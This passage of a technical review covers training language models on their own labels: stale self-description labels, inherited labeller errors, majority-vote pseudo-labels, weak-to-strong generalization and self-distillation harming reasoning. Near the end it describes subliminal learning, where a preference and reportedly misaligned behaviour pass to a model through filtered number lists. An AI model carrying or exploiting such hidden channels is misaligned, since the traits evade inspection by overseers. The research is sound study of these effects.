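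To limit changes in the model's behaviour, they tested a KL penalty, weighted λ, for answering the questions differently from the original model, and agreement then settled at about 86%. Such a penalty keeps the labels more accurate without relabelling. It suits a run whose only purpose is self-description, but it would work against a run also meant to improve the model's mathematics.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes the same precaution with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model learns a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. Both roles share the same weights, and the paper warns that drift might make the observer "learn to describe an assistant that no longer exists". The training therefore includes steps that pull the assistant back towards its original outputs.

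The labels still went out of date. After training, the researchers drew five new responses to each of 120 training prompts and checked the old labels against them. They found that 70% of the labels predicting the assistant's behaviour still applied, compared with 34% of those describing a trait of a given response, such as a persona or tone. These figures probably overstate how far the labels went out of date, because a label about one response often mentions details, even quotations, that the original model might not have repeated either. The paper gives no matching figure for new responses from the original model. Some of the change is clearly real, though, since the median response shrank from 178 words to 140 on the first set of prompts and from 462 to 314 on the other, and many responses now gave only the answer.

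### Whether the learner copies a stale label

A stale label does harm only if the learner copies it. A learner could fit its labels by memorising which answers go with which kinds of question, and it would then keep describing the old model. It could also fit them by working out what it would do and reporting that, and its reports would then change along with its behaviour.

Binder and colleagues tested this by changing a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They first trained GPT-4o on 30,000 examples from several datasets, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and correct answers taken from its own behaviour. They then trained it on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the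 old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had moved towards the new behaviour but were still mostly wrong about it. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

All 30,000 first-stage labels described GPT-4o's earlier behaviour, so a model that had only memorised them should have favoured the old answers.

Guo and colleagues found a stronger effect when the behaviour changed during training. With the KL penalty, the learner's explanations matched its own current behaviour on about 88% of the hint questions, and matched the original model's behaviour, which it had been trained on, in 78.5%. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time, compared with 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for explaining refusals. Without the penalty, the learner described the original model better than itself.

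Guo and colleagues tested whether training had simply made the learner's behaviour easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the learner's new behaviour. The copy explained that behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the learner had some advantage in describing itself. The researchers also copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the learner trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the explanations had come to rely on the same computation as the answers.

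They hypothesize that the learner comes to describe itself better than it describes the original when most labels stay true during training, because reporting its own behaviour then fits nearly all the data and the stale labels act as noise. They tested this by regenerating the labels at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the learner's current behaviour. At 70% agreement or more, the learner came to describe itself better than it described the original. At 60% or less, its explanations broke down.

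That threshold is unlikely to be general. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate than usual in this experiment because noisy labels did little damage at the normal one. In another experiment, they took all the explanation labels from a Llama model, whose labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The learner still described itself better than it described either original model, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Raising the learning rate also widened this advantage, even as the learner's behaviour moved further from the labels. Guo and colleagues present this result as evidence against their own hypothesis.

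Their refusal experiments are relevant to the "I would refuse" case. Mixing in harmful requests paired with blunt refusals changed how the model refused, and its explanations changed to match, although the explanation labels stayed the same. But the data contained hardly any cases in which removing the user's stated role made the model start refusing, and the learner never learned to report that outcome.

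It is also unclear how much models draw on knowledge of themselves. Li and colleagues found that a model trained to explain its own computations generally does better than a different model trained to explain them, even a more capable one. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* found that two larger models trained on the observer's data were much worse than the observer at detecting the assistant's misbehaviour. The study described next found no consistent advantage of this kind. If a model learns only general patterns about how language models behave, it cannot notice that a label about itself is out of date.

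### A test of relabelling

Zeng, Assis and Wang (*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, 2026) directly compared stored and refreshed labels. They built nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, how often some feature would appear in its output and how likely it was to answer correctly. Another language model proposed edits, the target model answered the original and edited prompts several times, and the observed change became the label.

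The training used reinforcement learning and LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Skill here means how far the score exceeds that of a simple rule that ignores the particular question. Averaged over the nine tasks, skill rose from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.080 to 0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B. Part of each gain came from answering in a valid format. Skill at predicting whether an answer would be correct stayed close to zero in all three models.

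For eight of the nine tasks, Zeng and colleagues computed the labels once from the initial model. They considered this reasonable because LoRA updates are fairly small and preserve much of a model's behaviour. In the ninth task, the learner writes an edit that should flip its own answer. Labels for these edits couldn't be computed in advance, so they ran the model on each proposed edit during training.

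To test the assumption, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the probability that an edit would flip its answer. In the supervised version, they relabelled either 100 or 1,000 records with the current model every 30, 62 or 125 steps. One format included the model's earlier responses in the training text, while the other contained only the probability. They repeated the test with reinforcement learning, relabelling 100 or 500 records every 6, 12 or 23 steps. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the learner scores a random edit that flips the answer higher than a random edit that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

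| Training method | AUROC, stored labels | AUROC, relabelled | Squared error, stored labels | Squared error, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with responses | 0.731 | 0.718–0.725 | 0.217 | 0.209–0.214 |
| Supervised, probability only | 0.667 | 0.633–0.693 | 0.290 | 0.223–0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.700 | 0.506–0.665 | not given | not given |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that relabelling brought no reliable gain in quality and added 25% to 60% to the training time. For the format with responses, they explained that the model's behaviour had changed too little after about 250 steps for new labels to differ much from the old ones. One of the six relabelling runs in that format timed out. In the probability-only format, the two schedules that relabelled every 30 steps beat the stored labels, but the other four did worse.

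The squared-error results differ slightly from the AUROC results, with relabelling giving a lower error than stored labels in all 11 supervised runs that finished. Slightly outdated probabilities could raise the squared error without changing how the learner ranks the edits, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. Zeng and colleagues treat squared error as a secondary measure, and the differences are small in the format with responses.

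The reinforcement-learning results are harder to explain. Every relabelling schedule did worse, and the worst fell to chance. If the model's behaviour had barely changed, the new labels would have been almost the same as the old ones and made little difference. Relabelling must have changed something else as well, or the test may have favoured the old labels. Zeng and colleagues say that the predictions in their validation measure came from the current model, but they don't say whether the correct answers did. If those answers described the original model, a model that had learned to predict its own changed behaviour would have scored lower for doing so.

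The conclusion also rests on a narrow range of training, since the test used one eight-billion-parameter model on one task, with LoRA at rank 32 (the rank sets how many weights the method adds). Guo and colleagues trained all the weights in their main experiments and saw far larger changes in behaviour within 1,000 steps. When they used LoRA with the penalty, the learner's advantage in describing its current self appeared at rank 96 but not at rank 80 or below. A low-rank learner may therefore change little in a short run but be less able to correct for the changes that accumulate in a long one. Long runs can move a model far from its frozen copy. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which concerns judgements of images and not labels about the model, a frozen verifier's rank correlation with outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over a run as the generator changed.

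## How the labeller's mistakes become the learner's

Labels about the problem don't go out of date, but some are wrong from the start. Whether the learner picks up these mistakes depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how many there are.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A labeller's error is systematic if something in the question predicts it, and random otherwise. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the labeller gets 30% of questions wrong at random. Among questions that look alike to the learner, 70% of the labels are right, so the loss is lowest when the learner gives the right answer a probability of 0.7. Its most probable answer to every question is then the right one, despite the wrong labels.

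Suppose instead that the labeller is wrong on every question that contains a double negative, and that these questions again make up 30% of the set. Double negatives are visible in the text, so the learner can lower its loss by giving the wrong answer whenever one appears, and more labels of this kind only reinforce the error.

Random errors average out only if the learner also applies what it learns from one question to similar ones. A learner that trains on a small set of examples many times can memorise each label separately, and then it copies the random errors too.

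*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared systematic and random label errors at equal label accuracy. The labellers were simple linear classifiers trained on part of the internal features that a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family computes for science questions. The student was a linear classifier with access to all the features, so it could reproduce any labeller. It improved little on its labellers and agreed with them more often than they were right. Burns and colleagues then flipped true labels at random until their accuracy matched that of the labellers, and students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. They also added random flips to one labeller's labels. The student trained on these roughly recovered the labeller's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

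For simple learners there is an exact formula. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, treat a student that fits the best linear approximation to its labels under squared error. They split the labeller's error into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a part e₂ that it can't:

labeller's mean squared error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

learner's mean squared error = ‖e₁‖² + A

The learner inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂. A is the part of the truth that the learner couldn't express even with perfect labels. In one example, the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in both settings, but the learner ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other.

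When the labeller is a copy of the learner, the learner can represent everything the labeller produces, so e₂ consists only of the part of the truth that neither can express. ‖e₂‖² then equals A, and the learner ends up exactly as wrong as the labeller. Language models aren't linear learners, but the formula explains why a copy needs a vote or extra context, either of which can yield labels that a single pass of the model would not.

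### What voting does to a wrong majority

Voting removes some errors and not others. A majority-vote label can be wrong because the sampled votes happened to favour the wrong answer, or because the model's most common answer is wrong however many votes the developer collects. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates the two. With two possible answers, m votes and a probability ρ that any one vote is right, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's true favourite is at most

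exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks exponentially as votes accumulate. If the favourite itself is wrong, though, more votes make the wrong label more certain.

Take 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The model is right 60% of the time on 800 of them and 40% of the time on the other 200, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. If the developer labels each question by a vote of five samples, the label is right when at least three are right. For a model that is right with probability p, this happens with probability

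10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which turns 0.6 into 0.683 and 0.4 into 0.317.

| Votes per label | Labels right on the 800 (%) | Labels right on the 200 (%) | Labels right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 61.0 |
| 31 | 87.2 | 12.8 | 72.3 |
| Very many | 100 | 0 | 80.0 |

A learner that fits the labels in the last row reaches 80% accuracy, a gain of 24 points without any ground-truth labels. Its expected number of wrong answers falls from 440 to 200. But on the 200 questions with wrong labels, its error rate rises from 60% to 100%. Before training, two samples on the same one of these questions disagreed 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so anyone who drew several samples could see that the answer was doubtful. After training, samples always agree, on the 200 wrong answers as well as the 800 right ones.

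Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, and on hard ones the votes scatter, so that a handful of samples can decide the label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. The arithmetic of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares solutions within a group, then adds to the problem, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If a share f of the samples match the label, each matching sample gets a positive score of

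√((1 − f)/f)

Each sample that matches the label gets a score of 0.33 when 90% of the samples match and 3 when 10% do. When few samples match, each one therefore has a large influence on the update, although the matching samples' scores add up to the same total in both cases.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels*, training on live votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems from 50.7% to 62.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 39.5% to 10.9%. The paper also proposes a method that weakens updates when the votes are scattered and protects answers on which the samples once agreed. With this method, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions rose to 45.3% instead of falling. Much of the damage must therefore have come from unreliable votes and the feedback between them, rather than from majorities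 that were wrong at the outset. But the new method still collapsed on AIME 2025 with two of the five models tested. One was the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose majority votes there were almost all wrong from the start, and handling scattered votes more carefully can't help when the votes agree on a wrong answer.

### A copy shares the learner's blind spots

Suppose the developer wants to check the trained learner in the example, which is right on 800 questions and wrong on 200. Another model with the same 80% accuracy, but whose errors are unrelated to the learner's, will disagree with it on 160 of its 200 mistakes. The model will also disagree with 160 of the learner's 800 right answers, but the developer can find 160 mistakes by checking where the two differ. The frozen copy's majority vote is also right 80% of the time, but it disagrees with the learner on none of the 200 because it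 makes the same mistakes.

Using single samples from the frozen copy doesn't help either. A sample is wrong 40% of the time on the 800 questions the learner answers correctly, and right 40% of the time on the 200 it answers incorrectly. Samples therefore contradict the learner equally often in both groups, so the disagreements don't show where the errors are.

The symmetry is specific to this example, and a real model's votes are often closer on questions it gets wrong. But in a real model, the labeller's and learner's errors still share an origin. If the text the model learned from led it to misread a piece of notation, both copies misread it. Giving the labeller a worked solution as extra context can break this link, because the labeller's mistakes then depend on something the learner never had.

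### Can the learner surpass its labeller?

It seems natural to say that the learner cannot surpass its labeller:

1. All the information in the labels comes from the labeller.
2. The loss is lowest when the learner reproduces the labels.
3. So the best that training can produce is a learner as good as the labeller.

In the 1,000-question example, whether the claim holds depends on what counts as the labeller. The learner scores 80%, which is far better than a single sample from the frozen copy (56%) and the same as the copy's vote. The conclusion doesn't follow even if the learner is compared with the labels themselves, because a learner that can't predict their random errors can fit them as well as it can and still answer better than many of them. Premise 1 also leaves out what the learner brings to training, such as knowledge the labeller lacks or a tendency to treat similar questions alike.

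In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used learners that knew more than their labellers. They fine-tuned large models in the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones, and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the labeller and the same large model trained on true labels. On 22 language-classification datasets, the learners closed more than 20% of the gap even when the difference in size was greatest, and the largest learners often closed more than 50%. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest labellers to over 40% when labeller and learner were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, it was only about 10%.

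The learners also imitated their labellers' mistakes. They usually agreed with the labeller more often than the labeller was right. When the learner was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it finished its first pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered a further 15% of the accuracy gap, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger learners copied fewer of the mistakes, so the small models' errors seem to have been hard for them to reproduce.

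To see what happens when imitation is easy, Burns and colleagues wrote the labeller's answer into each prompt, and the share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. They conjecture that, of two learners equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalise worse. A learner that starts as a copy of its labeller reproduces the labeller's outputs before any training, so it is closer to this extreme case than to the main experiments. Burns and colleagues also added a loss that reinforces the learner's own confident answers, which raised the share recovered to nearly 80% at the widest gap. This loss has less to offer a copy, because the copy's confident answers are at first the same as the labeller's.

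A labeller's errors can also be corrected without any extra knowledge, if similar inputs have the same answer and the learner treats them alike. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved this for classification. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as shifting or cropping a picture, can make them coincide or nearly so. Expansion is the condition that any small set of examples from one class has a neighbourhood several times larger than itself. In symbols, for every set V that makes up at most a share a of class i,

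Pᵢ(neighbours of V) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

where Pᵢ measures the share of the class and c is the expansion factor. A second condition, separation, requires that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. μ is the share of examples for which this fails.

Apply expansion to the examples with wrong labels. Their neighbourhood is at least c times as large as the set itself, so they have at least c − 1 times as many correctly labelled neighbours. If the learner has to answer neighbours alike, following the wrong labels means contradicting a larger number of right ones, and the loss is lower when it ignores them. The theorem requires that the labeller be wrong on less than a third of every class and that c be above 3. The learner's error is then at most

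(2/(c − 1)) × labeller's error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ

With c = 5, a labeller error of 12% and μ = 0.5%, the bound is 6% + 1.25%, or 7.25%. As c falls to 3, the first term rises to the labeller's full error and the guaranteed improvement disappears.

The result holds only if training explicitly penalises the learner for giving neighbouring inputs different answers. The conditions also exclude the kind of error that matters most in the worked example. If the 200 questions all use a notation that the model misreads, rephrasing one of them gives another question in the same notation, with another wrong label, so the set's neighbourhood is hardly larger than the set itself. Wei and colleagues supported the expansion condition with generated images, where a misclassified picture usually had correctly classified ones close by. For open-ended questions put to a language model, it isn't clear what should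 count as a class or a neighbour.

Work since then has mostly studied learners that are stronger than their labellers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, found settings in which the learner's error falls at the best possible rate as data increase, even though the labeller's doesn't fall at all. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found one regime, in simple two-layer networks, in which the learner's error scales as the square of the labeller's, so cutting the labeller's error tenfold cuts the learner's a hundredfold. They also found regimes with no improvement. In their model a stronger network is a wider one, and a frozen copy is as wide as its learner, so the gains don't carry over directly.

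Other follow-up papers find limits to this approach. In the regression framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on biased labels does not lead to the truth, no matter how much data there is. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the labeller and the training objective, and advises against long training because it makes the learner overfit the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that the results still fall short of training on true labels.

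### Errors that persisted or grew

Researchers encountered this problem in image classification before it appeared in language models. Tarvainen and Valpola had warned of confirmation bias, in which a network trains on its own wrong predictions and becomes more confident in them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured this bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a classifier on small photographs in ten classes, using human labels for some images and the network's own predicted probabilities for the rest.

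With 500 human labels, the plain version of this method had an error rate of 52.44%. A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error rate of 43.64%, so the self-made labels apparently did harm, although the second figure comes from a different set of test images and a somewhat better training recipe. With 4,000 human labels, the error rate was 11.40% with self-made labels and 19.26% without, so the method helped when the network started out better. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty in its wrong answers rose steeply during training. They reduced the error rate with 500 labels to 13.68% by training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels and by putting at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100.

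Their network relabelled the images after every pass over the data, so any increase in its confidence could carry into the next labels and grow. A frozen labeller prevents this if the labels are probabilities. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 60%, the label stays at 60%, and training doesn't push the learner to be more certain than that. A majority-vote label would turn that 60% into complete certainty in one step, even though the labeller never changes.

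The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, Findings of EACL 2026). Earlier studies disagreed about whether a model can improve by training on its own text. Studies that found improvement tended to use strong models, carefully designed prompts and tests of practical tasks, while those that found collapse used small models and unguided text. Nakamura and colleagues combined strong models with the simplest possible procedure. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family with published training data. In each round, a fixed copy of the model wrote a billion tokens, continuing from 0, 3 or 64 tokens of its original training text. The model then trained on that text and replaced the fixed copy for the next round, which makes this a case of periodic refresh.

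They measured the average score on six standard tests and the perplexity on the original training text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token, so lower is better. The results with no starting text were as follows.

| Rounds of self-training | 7B, average score | 7B, perplexity | 13B, average score | 13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
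| 0 | 59.9 | 11.038 | 65.3 | 9.607 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.340 | 64.5 | 9.316 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.654 | 64.2 | 9.955 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.836 | 63.6 | 10.242 |

The average score was below the original model's in all 18 cases (two model sizes, three lengths of starting text and three rounds), but the losses were small, at most 2.2 points. Perplexity rose in every case in this table except the larger model's first round. That exception may not be real, since another table in the same paper shows perplexity rising from 10.500 to 10.603 for what appears to be the same pair of models.

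To rule out a faulty training set-up, they trained the original models on a billion tokens of human-made corpus text with the same settings. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3, while perplexity fell for both. Filtering didn't produce a gain. They had the smaller model write three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, which gave averages of 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively. Differences in text variety didn't explain the results either. GPT-4o compared samples of the smaller model's text with the original corpus and preferred the corpus in 86% of cases after one round and 98% after three.

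Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in the naive procedure, and that reported successes come from additions to the pipeline. The first claim is well supported for the procedure they tested. It has no vote, extra context or judging step to give the labeller an advantage over the learner, so by the zero-gradient argument, such training shouldn't improve the model. Random drift could explain a slow decline. Refreshing the labeller may add to it, because training builds one round's random sampling errors into the weights that generate the next round's text, which makes the errors systematic. The second claim is an inference, since they didn't test any of the more elaborate pipelines.

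### Lock-in

A labeller's error is locked in when it has become a stable habit of the learner and nothing inside the training loop can correct it. If the learner drifts away from a stored label, training pulls it back equally well whether the label is right or wrong.

Two versions of the 1,000 questions show why the loop can't detect the error. In both, the frozen labeller's votes split 60 to 40 on every question, but the majority is right on all 1,000 in the first version and wrong on 200 in the second. The software uses only the questions and the model's outputs, which are the same in both versions, to compute the vote shares, the loss, the reward, the divergence from the frozen copy and the agreement between samples. All of these numbers are therefore the same at every step of training, but the learner finishes with an accuracy of 100% in the first version and 80% in the second.

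Adding more labellers doesn't remove the difficulty if they share an error. Li and Cai show that the labellers' disagreements reveal how their errors differ but not what those errors share. They construct two cases with the same inputs and the same two labellers but different true labels. Training on the first labeller lowers the mean squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one case and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. Without the true labels, any rule for deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

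The theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that neighbouring inputs have the same answer and that most labels are right. These assumptions rule out the unfavourable case, and a developer who makes them is adding information from outside the loop. Some errors can be detected inside the loop because they produce contradictions. If the model answers A to a question and B to a rephrasing of it, at least one answer is wrong, and software can find the conflict without knowing the right answer. Software can't detect an error this way if the model makes it in every phrasing.

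The internal metrics can even improve as the model gets worse. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024), GPT-2 trained on each passage it had just written, so the labeller changed along with the learner. The model's loss on Wikipedia articles rose, and it ended up repeating itself. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero, because repetitive text is very easy to predict for the model that writes it.

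Safeguards based on agreement have the same weakness. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* stores a model's solutions to a problem the first time they all reach the same answer. If a later majority vote gives a different answer, it discards the new votes and trains on the stored solutions again. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%, presumably because most unanimous answers were right. But where the unanimous answer was wrong, the method would discard later votes that could have corrected it.

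## What the learner picks up besides the answers

A correct label can still make the learner worse, because the learner imitates the labeller's reasoning as well as its answer. It can also take on preferences that nobody could find by reading the label.

### Reasoning with the solution in view

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how extra context changes the way a model writes. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, on 100 competition problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. The model answered each problem at four levels of help, and they counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt or a second look: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

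| Extra context | Correct (%) | Mean length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning behind it | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after reading a full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The uncertainty words didn't fall only because the responses were shorter. Their rate dropped from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

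A labeller that scores the learner's text passes this habit on token by token. While the two copies still have the same weights, whether training raises or lowers the probability of a token v depends on the sign of

log [p(v | problem, solution, text so far) / p(v | problem, text so far)]

Whether training makes a token more or less likely depends on the logarithm of the labeller's probability for it divided by the learner's. Robert and Qader credit Shen and colleagues with identifying this quantity as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the extra context. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and the labeller, which has the solution, gives it 0.02. The logarithm is −2.3, so training makes "wait" less likely. If the learner gives "therefore" 0.10 and the labeller gives it 0.30, the logarithm is +1.1 and training makes the word more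 likely. Kim and colleagues measured a mean divergence between the two copies of 0.076 over all frequent tokens. Every form of the uncertainty words they measured was above that mean, and one form of "Hmm" was at 0.516.

### Correct solutions that lowered accuracy

To test whether the change in style matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses it had written without help, and separately on 800 it had written correctly with the full solution in its context.

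| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Correct responses written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Correct responses written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so label errors can't explain the difference. But the responses written with the solution were also shorter, at roughly 2,000 tokens against 12,000, so this comparison can't separate the effect of fewer uncertainty words from the effect of shorter responses.

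Kim and colleagues therefore penalised the words in an ordinary GRPO run, with no labeller involved. They set the score of each of the ten words to −0.5 or lower wherever the model wrote one, even in a correct solution. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, as under self-distillation, though by less. They suggest the effect was smaller because the word list missed other expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". The experiment is the best evidence that suppressing the words causes some of the harm. It doesn't show that expressing doubt itself helps, because a model that stops writing "wait" or "check" probably also stops rechecking its work.

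The harm also appeared when a frozen labeller that was given the solution scored the learner's own attempts, using the method of Hübotter and colleagues. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, while training with GRPO improved it slightly on both. One AIME problem asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that the two numbers read across sum to 999 and the three numbers read down sum to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the two digits in each column sum to 9 and that the digits in the top row sum to 8. It then left out the second condition, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The model trained with GRPO kept checking its constraints and reached the correct answer, 45.

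Kim and colleagues also conclude that self-distillation lowers the model's internal uncertainty, which they measure by the entropy of its next-token distributions (how widely it spreads probability over tokens). Entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model, but it barely changed in Qwen3-8B set to answer without a long reasoning phase, going from 0.100 to 0.099.

Instructing the labeller to write a full trace and include as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. The responses it wrote with the solution grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, and their uncertainty words increased from 8.8 to 31.4, but training with this labeller still caused a large drop in accuracy.

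These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who reported gains in mathematics from a labeller that read worked solutions. To explain the difference, Kim and colleagues point out that Zhao and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, for the labeller but not for the learner. Such a labeller can teach the learner to deliberate more, even when the labeller has the solution in its context. When Kim and colleagues tried this set-up on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose at first and then declined. With thinking mode on for both copies, it declined throughout.

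### Why chemistry gained where mathematics lost

In chemistry, Hübotter and colleagues' method had beaten GRPO while producing much shorter answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and mathematics results to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and a tenth of the set is used for testing. In the mathematics run, the model trained on about 14,000 distinct problems and was tested on competitions not in the training data. A model trained repeatedly on the same six types can learn a direct approach to each, so hesitation adds tokens without helping much. On an unfamiliar problem, the first approach may be wrong, and the model has to detect this and try another.

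They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and cut response length by up to a factor of eight. With 512, responses kept getting shorter, and this began to hold the training score below GRPO's. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, accuracy dropped most when the training set was smallest, and even the full set left the model less accurate than before training.

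The experiment varied the number of mathematics problems, not the subject, so the explanation for the chemistry result remains a hypothesis. The results suggest that a narrow training set hides the harm. If so, the chemistry model might also have lost accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of chemistry questions, which its test set didn't contain.

### Which extra context does less damage

How much accuracy a model loses depends partly on how it reasoned before training. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which a labeller with extra context lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but improved instruction-tuned models, which mostly answer directly. One of Kim and colleagues' results fits this pattern. Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off used few uncertainty words before training, and self-distillation raised its accuracy on AMC 2023 from 67% to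 73%, but lowered it slightly on AIME 2024.

The kind of context the labeller reads also matters. In a comparison that Robert and Qader also describe, Kara and Ersoy gave one labeller the reference solution and another a critique of the learner's answer. The critique copied the learner's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the learner's own style. It led to scores 5.27 points higher than the reference solution did. The reference solution changed the labeller's probabilities at every token, including those in steps that were already right, while the critique changed them only where the reasoning had failed.

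Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of context for the labeller. The learner scored 59.5 on C-Eval, a test of academic knowledge in Chinese, when the labeller was given only the final answer as context, 63.0 when it was given no extra context, and 71.3 when it was given hints about the steps that left the calculations undone. Their labeller was a stronger model than the learner, so the ranking may not hold when the labeller is a frozen copy of the learner.

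Even when the labeller is given a correct solution from the model itself, training can narrow the range of approaches the learner uses. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the labeller one of the model's own successful attempts, chosen at random. Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. A randomly chosen success usually follows the model's most common approach, so training reinforces that approach and the rarer ones disappear.

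### A preference carried by numbers

A developer could notice the missing uncertainty words by reading the labels. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a learner can also acquire a preference from labels that have no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. Give the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to love a certain animal.
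2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on these replies, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask that copy for its favourite animal, in 50 wordings with 100 answers each.

Here, the frozen labeller's extra context is an instruction to love a particular animal. "Wolf" appeared in 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a labeller instructed to love wolves.

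Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but much less consistently in models with public weights. They also reported that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in this way. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that transfer requires shared starting weights.

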